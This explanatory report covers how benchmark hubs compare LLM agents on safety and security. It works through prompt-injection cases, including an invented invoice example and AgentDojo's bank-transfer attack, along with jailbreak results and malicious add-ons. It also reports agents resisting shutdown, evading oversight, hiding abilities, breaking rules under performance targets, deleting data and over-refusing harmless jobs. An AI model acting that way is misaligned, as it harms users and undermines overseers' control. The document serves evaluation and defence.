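# Benchmark hubs for comparing the safety and security of LLM agents

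## Background: agents, harnesses, benchmarks and hubs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an environment to carry them out in and a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark hub is a public site or shared codebase that runs or collects several benchmarks so that people can compare AI systems. Hubs for safety and security compare LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs) joined to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. An agent is safe if it doesn't cause harm, whatever the reason, and secure if it withstands attacks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 safety benchmarks for agents. Research groups have mostly built these benchmarks independently, each with its own tasks, software and scoring, so two scores on the same hub may measure different things.

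### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), it has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file, but other software, called the agent harness, has to carry out the request. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, is an agent harness with a Claude model inside it. "Agent" has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), though most accounts describe a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goal.

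*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, describes this arrangement mathematically. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$, which consists of the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. The harness first builds the context $c_t = C(s_t)$, which is the model's only input. The model then samples an action $a_t$ from its response distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The harness executes the action, collects the result and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$. These steps repeat until the harness's stopping rule ends the run. The agent is the model and harness together. The scorer gives the whole record of the run a number between 0 and 1. Because actions are sampled, the same agent can behave differently when it runs the same task twice.

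Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, contrasts mini-SWE-agent, whose harness is 100 lines of Python, with Claude Code, which has its own permission system and plugins.

### Why an agent's safety differs from a chatbot's

A filter can catch a harmful sentence after a chatbot produces it, but it can't undo a file deletion by an agent. Li and colleagues list this irreversibility first among their reasons for treating agent safety separately. Recent accidents show how fast the damage can happen. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the founder of the software company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds and blamed an AI agent. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

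Agents also act in sequence, so one bad step can lead to another, and each action changes the files or databases that the agent will consult later. People have fewer chances to intervene. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, said that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*). Li and colleagues add that deception or resistance to correction, which might be confined to a single reply from a chatbot, can carry over into an agent's stored state and later actions.

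The remaining difference is that an agent's work involves reading emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted to make the agent act against its user. The attack works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. A chatbot with web search has the same weakness, but an agent can act directly on the planted instructions, for instance by forwarding the user's private mail to the attacker.

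### One task from prompt to score

An invented example shows how a benchmark task produces a score. A tester sets up an isolated computer with a folder of twelve invoices, an empty ledger and a list of suppliers with their bank account numbers. The tester adds a line below the total on the seventh invoice, telling whoever processes the file to replace that supplier's account number with a new one. The user's harmless prompt asks the agent to sort the invoices by supplier and enter the amounts in the ledger.

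An evaluation framework is the software that launches the tasks, runs the agent, logs its actions and calls the scorer. To start the test, it passes the prompt to the agent harness, which adds its own standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends everything to the model. The model replies with a request to open the first invoice. The harness opens it, appends the contents to the context and calls the model again.

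When the agent reads the seventh invoice, the planted line enters the context as more text, alongside the user's request. The model may ignore it, warn the user about it, abandon the job, or request a change to the supplier's record. If the model requests the change, the harness may execute it at once, ask a person to approve it, or reject it because the agent lacks permission. The attempt ends when the model reports that it has finished or when the harness reaches a step limit. One attempt by one agent at one task is called a run, or in some papers a trial or rollout.

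The scorer then examines the log and the state of the computer to check whether the ledger holds twelve correct entries and the account numbers are unchanged. The agent's closing message cannot establish either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Real benchmarks have the same structure. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI used for its experiments, pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task in each scenario. An agent that completes the injection task counts as hijacked.

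### Six things that produce the score

The invoice score depends on the model, the agent harness, the environment, the attack, the scorer and the number of runs. Changing any of them changes what the score means, even if the benchmark's name stays the same.

Readers usually believe they are comparing models, and models do differ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each model had at least one successful attack against it, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. A tester can attribute such a difference to the model only by holding the other five things constant.

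The tester could keep the same model but install an agent harness that asks a simulated person to approve every change to a supplier's record. If that person always declines, the attack fails with any model, and the score measures the approval rule. The harness can also make a large difference in capability tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, of 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some readers attribute such scores to the model, others to the benchmark or the complete agent.

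The environment limits what an attack can achieve. If the test computer holds no supplier list, the planted instruction has nothing to change, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the agent would be safe at a company where it can edit payment details. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that an injection does limited damage through a tightly confined agent but could extract data through one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

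Changing the attack can change a score more than switching models usually does. When CAISI tested an agent built on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in development. The 11% figure measured the agent's resistance only to attacks that nobody had adapted to it. The model is old, but this lesson about testing still applies.

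Changing the scorer can reverse a comparison based on the same runs. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's written policy. On retail tasks, the benchmark's own scorer passed 239 runs without the gate and 229 with it, so the gate appeared to lower the pass count slightly. But the agent had broken the policy in 52 of the 239 passing runs without the gate and in 11 of the 229 with it. Removing those runs leaves 187 passes without the gate and 218 with it. This count depends on reading the policy as requiring the agent to get separate confirmation for each action.

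Averaging repeated runs of a test gives a steadier estimate of the success rate per attempt, while counting any success across several attempts measures the chance that at least one works. When CAISI tried each of five injection tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over all 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the figure would have been almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time. Requiring an agent to succeed on every run lowers the success rate instead. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of completing a task has only about a 42% chance of completing it three times in a row.

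### Attack success, over-refusal and safe completion

Suppose the tester runs the invoice task 100 times, with one planted instruction in each run, and counts only a changed account number as a safety violation. The invented results below give three different rates for the same agent.

| What happened | Runs | Task completed | Attack succeeded | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices sorted, account unchanged | 70 | yes | no | yes |
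| Invoices sorted, account changed | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Invoices not sorted, account changed | 5 | no | yes | no |
| Agent declined the job, account unchanged | 10 | no | no | no |
| **Runs that count** | **100** | **85** | **20** | **70** |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. Here it is 20% with one attempt. An agent that was too weak to open the invoices, or that declined every job, would score 0%, the best possible result.

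Measuring over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, identifies the second kind of agent. The user asked only for sorted invoices, so the ten runs in which the agent declined the whole job are over-refusals. An agent that reported the suspicious line and finished the other work would not be over-refusing. In other tasks, refusal is correct. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tasks in which the agent can complete 735 safely and should refuse the other 1,265. The judge, a language model that reads and scores each run, receives a label showing which kind of task it is, so that it can score refusals correctly.

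The safe completion rate is the share of runs in which the agent did the task and broke no safety rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) calls it "completion under policy" and defines it as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is 1 if it complied with the policy and 0 otherwise. The multiplication happens within each task, so a reader cannot recover the rate from separate averages. In the invoice example the agent completed 85% of runs and complied in 80%. Those two figures alone would fit any safe completion rate from 65% to 80%.

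The gap can be very wide. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model on office-style file work. Agents completed the task in 93.73% of runs, but 70.65% of those completed runs were unsafe, so at most 27.5% of all runs were both completed and safe. The combination with the highest completion rate, 98.48%, acted unsafely in almost nine out of ten of the runs it completed.

### Words that papers use differently

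The term "harness" causes the most confusion because it has two current meanings. It comes from software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts that runs code under controlled conditions. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces how machine-learning researchers adopted the term for evaluation software before developers applied it to the software around a model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses "harness" for the evaluation framework and "scaffold" for the agent's own software, while *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses "harness" for the agent's own software. A statement that all the agents ran in the same harness could therefore mean that only the model varied, or merely that one program launched all the tests.

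"Scaffold" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it only for what developers assemble before the model runs, such as prompts and tool definitions, and use "harness" for the software that executes the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because harnesses rebuild those prompts and definitions while the agent works. The terms "agent harness" and "evaluation framework" avoid both ambiguities.

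"Security" sometimes covers accidents too. The Frontier Model Forum includes accidental harm to users under agent security, although its brief concentrates on attacks. If security covers only attacks, an invoice agent that deletes the ledger by mistake has failed at safety, while one that obeys a planted instruction has failed at both safety and security.

"Trustworthiness" has no agreed operational definition. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that authors use it as a synonym for safety, for helpfulness, or for whatever an evaluation does not otherwise cover, and proposes five properties of trustworthiness. In this report, the term means safety and security together, with reliability where a source measures it.

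### Who uses comparisons

Buyers want to decide which agent to deploy and what access to give it, so they need scores for the complete agent in the harness they will use. Developers want to know whether a new model or a changed prompt has made their product worse. Anthropic reports that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them need weeks to check it. Governments compare models to learn which carry particular risks. CAISI, for example, found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. It also worked with its British counterpart, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the design of the 13-model contest, according to Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. Researchers want to learn whether a defense works and why, so they need to change one component at a time.

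## Choosing what to measure: what agent safety and security benchmarks cover

An agent that refuses every criminal request may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, so anyone comparing agents first has to decide which dangers matter. Sorting the benchmarks by the source of the danger makes this easier. The source may be the user, material the agent reads, a hazard in ordinary work, a performance target, a company rule, another agent, or the agent's own tendencies.

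### Harmful users

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent will do harmful tasks that its user openly asks for. It has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four versions, for a total of 440, which differ in how much detail they give and whether they name the first tool to use. The agent works with 104 synthetic tools, small functions that imitate programs such as a search engine or an email program but have no effect outside the test.

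One fraud task asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The scorer checks whether the agent called the three tools it needed, called them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for the passport. Fixed code makes the first three checks, and a judge reads only the email. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit.

Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart, in this case emailing a consulate about a lost passport. The counterparts help show whether a low harm score comes from refusal or inability. In 2024 a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. The jailbroken agent scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless set, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent.

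Most newer models do much better on this test. Li and colleagues ran 50 of the public tasks on 11 models as part of a wider study of whether benchmarks agree. On a scale where 1 is the least safe, ten models scored between 0.04 and 0.20, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.74.

Each AgentHarm task is a single request in English with no follow-up, so the benchmark can't show whether a persistent user would eventually get the agent to help. Its fake tools also make the tasks easier than the real crimes would be. For anyone comparing complete agents, the main drawback is that the scorer depends on those tools, so an agent whose harness can't load them is hard to test.

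### Planted instructions

AgentDojo, which CAISI used in its hijacking experiments, tests agents that work with untrusted data. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe simulated environments for office work, Slack messages, travel booking and banking. Together these have 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives the number of security cases:

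$$40\times 6+21\times 5+20\times 7+16\times 9=629$$

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and planted text contains an instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. Code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent the attacker money. The developers avoided an LLM judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. They report how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

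The number of AgentDojo cases depends on the version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs. A US government catalog entry, *agentdojo inspect*, describes a modified copy that fixes bugs, removes some poor tasks and adds injection tasks about mass data theft, which the original project has since adopted. Two AgentDojo scores may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

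Current figures are harder to find than old ones. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents a version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. In June 2025, the standard attack in this version succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o. The original leaderboard gives 47.69% for the same GPT-4o model. Inspect Evals uses its own agent loop and a fixed version of the tasks, either of which could explain the gap.

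Li and colleagues' 2026 attack success rates for AgentDojo may be inverted. They calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. Inspect Evals defines that score as the agent avoiding the attacker's goal, but the security function in the original paper checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. If the original meaning applies, the subtraction makes the safest models look the least safe. The published rates are 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet none of these models fell for a single attack when the same team ran another injection benchmark, so the rates need checking before they are used.

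AgentDojo can also overstate how well a defense works. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, and the attack success rate fell to 7.5%. This worked because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending. The tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in just 17% of cases. An invoice agent has to edit records to do its job, so the same defense would protect it less. AgentDojo also gives the agent one task at a time, so it doesn't test injections that take effect during a later task, when the agent has the tools the attack needs.

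InjecAgent has more cases, 1,054, but they are simpler. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it gives the model a single piece of malicious data as if a tool had returned it, and doesn't test how the agent plans. In Li and colleagues' 2026 run of 50 cases per model, which used the stronger of InjecAgent's two attack settings, no attack succeeded against ten of the twelve models, but 42% succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick. InjecAgent can still identify a weak model but hardly distinguishes between the others.

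Other injection benchmarks cover more kinds of attacks and settings. According to Li and colleagues, Agent Security Bench tests 16 types of attack against 11 defenses, using more than 400 tools, and includes attacks on the agent's memory. WASP tests agents that browse the web. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's developers call "security by incompetence". A more capable agent could lose that protection. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a defense, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

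### Hazards in ordinary work

Agents can also cause damage when nobody wants them to. OpenAgentSafety has 356 tasks in which the agent uses a real command line, web browser, messaging program and Python inside containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. Fixed rules and a judge together score the runs. Li and colleagues report that harmless prompts led to unsafe behavior in 50% to 86% of the tasks where a hazard arose. These percentages leave out tasks where no hazard arose, so they don't measure how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary use.

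Agent-SafetyBench runs 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments and uses a small model trained to judge the results. It sorts failures into ten kinds, such as calling a tool with incomplete information, which helps a developer decide what to fix. An agent should refuse well over half of the tasks, so Agent-SafetyBench also belongs partly with the benchmarks about harmful users. None of the 16 agents in the original 2024 study scored above 60%, but those models are from two years ago. A systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, rates the Agent-SafetyBench and AgentHarm studies as having a low risk of bias. That rating covers the quality of the research, not whether the tasks match a particular buyer's risks.

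ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to make up a plausible result for each tool call instead of running the tool, which allowed the developers to cover 311 tools with 144 test cases. Li and colleagues estimate that emulation takes about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. ToolEmu is more useful for finding possible accidents than for estimating how common they are.

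### Targets and company rules

ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break a legal, ethical or safety constraint to reach a performance target. It has 40 scenarios from six professional fields, in which the agent has a command line inside a container. Each scenario has a mandated form, which instructs the agent to achieve a result, and an incentivized form, which only pressures it through a performance measure. Four judges rate the severity of each violation, and a run counts as misaligned if the median rating is 3 or more. Judges don't rate models from their own family.

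The rates in Li and colleagues' 2026 table range from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.4 at 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45%. Li and Fung, the survey's first two authors, also helped write ODCV-Bench, so the assessment isn't independent. With about 80 runs per model, the benchmark can distinguish models with very different rates but not those with similar ones. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 16% to 34%.

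ST-WebAgentBench tests whether agents follow rules that an organization sets for itself. Its 375 web tasks come with written policies, such as getting the user's consent or staying within certain boundaries, and software checks whether the agent follows them. On average, agents stayed within policy on fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they completed. A good result shows that an agent can follow these policies, but a company with unusual approval rules would have to test those separately.

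### Other agents and the agent's own tendencies

Agents that work together can leak information or mislead each other without an outside attacker. MAGPIE gives groups of agents 200 tasks that require them to share some information and keep the rest private. According to Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite instructions not to, and GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1%. TAMAS adds deliberate attacks, such as a compromised agent or colluding agents, in 300 cases from fields such as healthcare and law. It tests agents in two multi-agent programs, AutoGen and CrewAI, so its results may not apply to agents that are connected differently.

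AgentMisalignment tests for harmful tendencies in the agent itself. Its nine evaluations give agents opportunities to avoid oversight, resist shutdown, hide their abilities or seek power. More capable models misbehaved more on average. Such rates can depend heavily on the setup, so a tester can't treat them as fixed properties of the model. In a separate scheming benchmark, for example, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

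### What 40 benchmarks cover between them

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, 17 of which had passed peer review. They sorted the 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. Some benchmarks have more than one main target, so the counts below add up to more than 40.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with this as a main target | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
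| Direct misuse | The agent carries out a harmful request | 4 | AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench |
| Prompt injection | The agent obeys planted instructions | 5 | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, WASP, Agent Security Bench |
| Tool misuse | The agent does damage during a harmless task | 5 | OpenAgentSafety, Agent-SafetyBench, ToolEmu |
| Goal misalignment | The agent reaches its goal by breaking a constraint | 4 | ODCV-Bench, ST-WebAgentBench |
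| Multi-agent risks | Agents collude, leak information or spread errors | 9 | MAGPIE, TAMAS |
| Memory and state | Corrupted or lost memory changes later behavior | 7 | Agent Security Bench |
| Environment | The agent harms its physical or digital surroundings | 3 | SafeAgentBench |
| Autonomy and control | The agent resists oversight or correction | 6 | AgentMisalignment |
| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data | 6 | MAGPIE, InjecAgent, ToolEmu, OpenAgentSafety |
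| Robustness | The agent behaves inconsistently, or small errors grow | 0 | none |

A category can have several benchmarks and still be covered narrowly. All three benchmarks on the environment, including SafeAgentBench, concern robots in simulated homes, so they don't measure whether an agent would disrupt a company's computer network. The memory benchmarks cover deliberate attacks, but none tests what happens when a harness shortens a long history to save space and drops a safety instruction. Li and colleagues connect this risk to a February 2026 incident in which an OpenClaw agent that had been told to confirm before acting began deleting its user's inbox.

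No benchmark mainly targets robustness, though seven partly cover it. A robustness benchmark might reword a request several times to see whether the agent stays safe, or check whether a mistake early in a long task leads to worse ones. Without such tests, a buyer can't tell whether a good score depends on the exact wording of the tasks.

The survey also classifies each benchmark along six axes that describe how it measures safety.

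| Axis | How the 40 benchmarks divide |
|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Material the agent reads 13, other agents 9, incentives or the task itself 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| Realism of the environment | Sandboxed 34, containerized 4, live 1, emulated by a model 1 |
| What the agent can do | Fixed tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
| Scoring method | Fixed rules 28, judge 7, mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
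| What the scorer assesses | Single actions 16, patterns of behavior 11, outcomes 10, underlying dispositions 3 |
| Safety and usefulness | Safety only 24, both reported separately 12, one combined measure 3, over-refusal 1 |

In the survey's terms, a sandboxed benchmark gives the agent isolated tools that may be real or imitations, while a containerized one runs real tools inside containers. The last row matters most when choosing between agents, because a safety-only score doesn't show whether an agent simply refuses every task. The 24 safety-only benchmarks include AgentHarm, even though it also has harmless versions of its tasks, so the total depends on whether one classifies benchmarks by their headline score or by the whole test. Only ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench weight their results by how bad the harm would be, so most benchmarks count an unnecessary notification the same as a payment to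 the wrong account.

The first author initially decided which risks each benchmark covers. Language models then reviewed the table and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the table's reliability. It is safer to check an entry against the original paper before relying on it.

### Checking the survey's coding of AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues describe AgentDojo's environments as collections of data objects for an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, and its tools as Python functions that read and change those objects. Their description of the design doesn't mention containers, though Li and colleagues class AgentDojo as containerized.

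Li and colleagues probably classify AgentDojo as containerized because of a later addition. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) added a suite called Workspace Plus, which according to Inspect Evals needs Docker, the usual software for running containers. Li and colleagues left the container tasks out of their own AgentDojo runs, and another table in their survey lists the environment as a tool-use simulation. Under their definitions, the original benchmark belongs in the sandboxed group. Moving it there would leave 35 sandboxed benchmarks and only three containerized ones, which would strengthen their point that realistic tests are rare.

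### Do realistic environments reveal more unsafe behavior?

The survey also concludes that rates of unsafe behavior are consistently higher on benchmarks with more realistic environments. If so, a buyer should expect an agent to behave less safely in real use than in a simple simulation. The main evidence is that agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks on OpenAgentSafety, which runs in containers, while the failure rate on ToolEmu, where a model imitates the tools, was 23.9%.

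The two benchmarks use different tasks, agents and scorers. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in a 2023 study, whereas the OpenAgentSafety range covers several later agents. Any of these differences could produce the gap. ToolEmu's false alarms would narrow it, because they make the imitation environment look more dangerous than a real one.

Other results in the survey don't follow the pattern either. Attacks in Agent Security Bench, a sandboxed benchmark, had an average success rate of up to 84.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved in 12% of runs on the containerized ODCV-Bench. These figures also come from different tasks, so they don't show that realism lowers the rate, and comparing published scores can't isolate its effect.

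The claim is plausible because an agent that can't operate a simulated tool may do no harm in the test but a lot of harm with software that works properly. But realistic software can also be harder to operate, which would make a clumsy agent look safer. A controlled test would run the same agents on the same tasks with the same scorer, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. RAS-Eval, a benchmark in the survey, supports both and could be a starting point. Until someone runs such a test, realism is a good reason to trust a benchmark's result more, but not to adjust another benchmark's score upward.

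### Which gaps newer benchmarks fill

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 cover some of what the survey found missing. SafeClawArena tests agents like OpenClaw, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and outside services. Users extend them with add-ons called Skills and Plugins, and people have found more than 1,184 malicious Skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, wrote 406 attack tasks for four parts of such an agent, which they call attack surfaces:

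- Skill supply-chain integrity covers harmful add-ons.
- Persistent state exploitation covers tampering with memory and settings.
- Cross-boundary data flow covers passwords and other secrets that leave the agent through messages, logs or tool calls.
- Indirect prompt injection covers instructions planted in documents.

The tests run the actual agent product inside a container and simulate only the Google Workspace services it connects to. Before each run, the tester plants uniquely marked passwords. Software then searches for those marks in nine output channels, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages and memory. Attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the product and model.

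Niu and colleagues compared their benchmark's coverage with that of seven earlier ones: ToolEmu, InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench, Agent Security Bench and R-Judge, which scores recorded runs. None had tasks about harmful add-ons. Agent Security Bench touched on persistent state, and six of the seven covered data flow only incidentally. Three had dedicated prompt injection tasks. Six used a harness that their own developers wrote, so their results may not apply to agents that people install.

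The comparison by Niu and colleagues makes the gap in memory testing look wider than it is. Li and colleagues list seven benchmarks with memory as a main target, but only one of them, Agent Security Bench, is among the seven in the comparison. SafeClawArena's clearer contribution is its use of real agent products. It doesn't cover accidents, because every task contains an attack.

EconSafeBench, described in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026), tests how agents behave under pressure to hit targets. It gives them jobs in five settings: managing investments, quoting market prices, giving financial advice, setting wages and running an online platform. Its 828 cases test for broken rules, deception, discrimination and misuse of private data. Fixed thresholds, such as the legal minimum wage, settle most cases. A judge decides the cases that depend on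 wording. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.1% of 92 decisions and did worst on euphemisms, where it tended to miss violations.

The design presents the same decision under three kinds of pressure. In one version the user asks the agent to break the rule, in another a manager or client pushes for it, and in the third the agent has only a target to meet. Most models broke rules less often in the third version. The exception was a limit on how much of a portfolio could go into a single asset. All eight models kept to the limit when a user asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. A benchmark made up of harmful requests would not have revealed these violations.

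A second part of EconSafeBench runs each agent for 30 periods with a continuous memory. The target rises every ten periods, while in a matched control it stays the same. Ling and colleagues compare the violation rates $V$ in the two conditions:

$$\text{DPA}=\frac{1-V_{\text{rising}}}{1-V_{\text{fixed}}}$$

A value below 1 means that the rising target reduced compliance. As a portfolio manager, GPT-5.4 broke the rule in 66.7% of the periods with a rising target and never in the control, which gives 0.333. It had broken rules in only 0.3% of the separate portfolio cases. Violations jumped as soon as no legal trade could meet the target. None of the eight models broke the rule in the first ten periods, but their average violation rate over the next ten was 87.5%.

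This partly fills a gap noted in the survey, that no benchmark follows an agent's safety over extended use. It shows what agents do when a target becomes impossible to reach legally. There was no sign that long use alone makes these agents less safe, since rule-breaking in the investment and wage controls stayed at 0% throughout. The long runs test only rule-breaking, not deception, discrimination or privacy.

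EconSafeBench calculates its violation rate only from runs in which the agent acted, so comparing agents requires looking at the separate rate of taking no action as well. Rankings also differ by category. GLM-5 had the lowest overall violation rate, 8.5%, but the highest rate of privacy violations, 41.7%.

Neither benchmark fills the gap in robustness or tests whether a safety instruction survives when the harness shortens the agent's history.

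### Matching benchmarks to an intended use

Choosing benchmarks starts with the agent's job rather than a list of popular tests. The tester first writes down what the agent can read, what it can change and who can give it instructions, then lists the harms that could follow. Each entry should name an observable event, such as "the agent pays the wrong supplier", because a general entry like "the agent is insecure" can't be tested.

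The next step is to find a benchmark for each harm. A good match has the same source of danger, gives the agent the power to do the damage, and has a scorer that would notice it. If any of these is missing, the match is only partial, and the tester should record what the benchmark leaves out. For the invoice agent from the earlier example, the result might look like this:

| Possible harm | Closest benchmark | What it leaves out |
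|---|---|---|
| A line planted in an invoice changes a supplier's account number | AgentDojo, banking tasks | The company's own records and approval steps |
| An employee asks the agent to help with fraud | AgentHarm, fraud tasks | Repeated requests and the company's own tools |
| The agent deletes the ledger while tidying files | OpenAgentSafety | How often this hazard arises in the job |
| The agent skips checks to meet a monthly target | ODCV-Bench, EconSafeBench | The department's actual targets |
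| The agent makes a large payment without approval | ST-WebAgentBench | The company's actual payment rules |
| A malicious add-on steals stored passwords | SafeClawArena | Harnesses unlike OpenClaw |
| The agent loses its approval rule when the harness shortens its history | None | Everything |
| The agent accepts a payment request after refusing the same request in other words | None | Everything |

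Running several benchmarks from one row doesn't make up for an empty row. For example, running InjecAgent as well as AgentDojo would give more information about planted instructions but none about the lost approval rule. When two benchmarks fit equally well, the better choice is usually the one that can run the complete agent and measures whether the agent finishes its work.

For the rows marked "None", the tester has to write a test or limit what the agent may do. To test the lost rule, the tester could give the agent enough invoices that the harness shortens the agent's history, then present a payment that needs approval. For the reworded request, Li and colleagues suggest at least five paraphrases of each test case. If the tester has no time for either test, the published comparison should list both harms as untested, and the company can keep the agent from making payments until someone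 has tested them.

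## Choosing a hub: four ways of bringing benchmarks together

The invoice agent's list of possible harms led to seven benchmarks, most of them from different research groups. Installing even one can be slow. Before Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. A hub saves much of that work, but the comparisons it supports depend on how it brings the benchmarks together. There are four main designs:

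- A shared framework runs benchmarks that other people wrote, using one piece of software.
- An in-house program writes its own tests and runs them on new models.
- A derived benchmark turns tasks from several older benchmarks into one new test.
- A result database collects existing scores and stores them in one format.

### HELM Safety, a forerunner for chat models

The shared framework was used for chat models before agents. In 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) ran five existing safety benchmarks on 24 models. The benchmarks covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One of them, XSTest, mixes safe and unsafe prompts, so it can also detect over-refusal.

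Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of HELM Safety's 120 combinations of model and benchmark already had a published score. Their table shows a full, current evaluation for only 17 combinations, and none for 16 of the 24 models. HELM Safety scored all 120, so a reader could compare any two models on the same five tests.

A complete grid is much easier to produce for chat models than for agents. A chat test usually involves sending a prompt and scoring the reply, and some of these benchmarks are small, such as SimpleSafetyTests with 100 prompts and HarmBench with 321. An agent test also needs working tools and an isolated computer, and one run can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

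### How HAL runs an agent

HAL, from Princeton University, applies the shared framework to agents. A developer connects an agent by wrapping it in a Python function that takes a task as input and returns the agent's responses:

$$\texttt{run(input)} \rightarrow \texttt{dict(responses)}$$

The framework doesn't need to know how the agent works inside. A test then goes through these steps:

1. The tester chooses an agent and a benchmark and starts the test with a single command.
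2. The framework prepares a place for the agent to run, which can be the tester's own computer, a container or a rented virtual machine. This environment is separate from the benchmark's own software, which may depend on old versions of other programs.
3. The framework calls the function with the task. While the agent works, a logging tool called Weave records every call to the model and counts the tokens.
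4. The function returns the agent's responses, and the benchmark's scoring procedure grades them.
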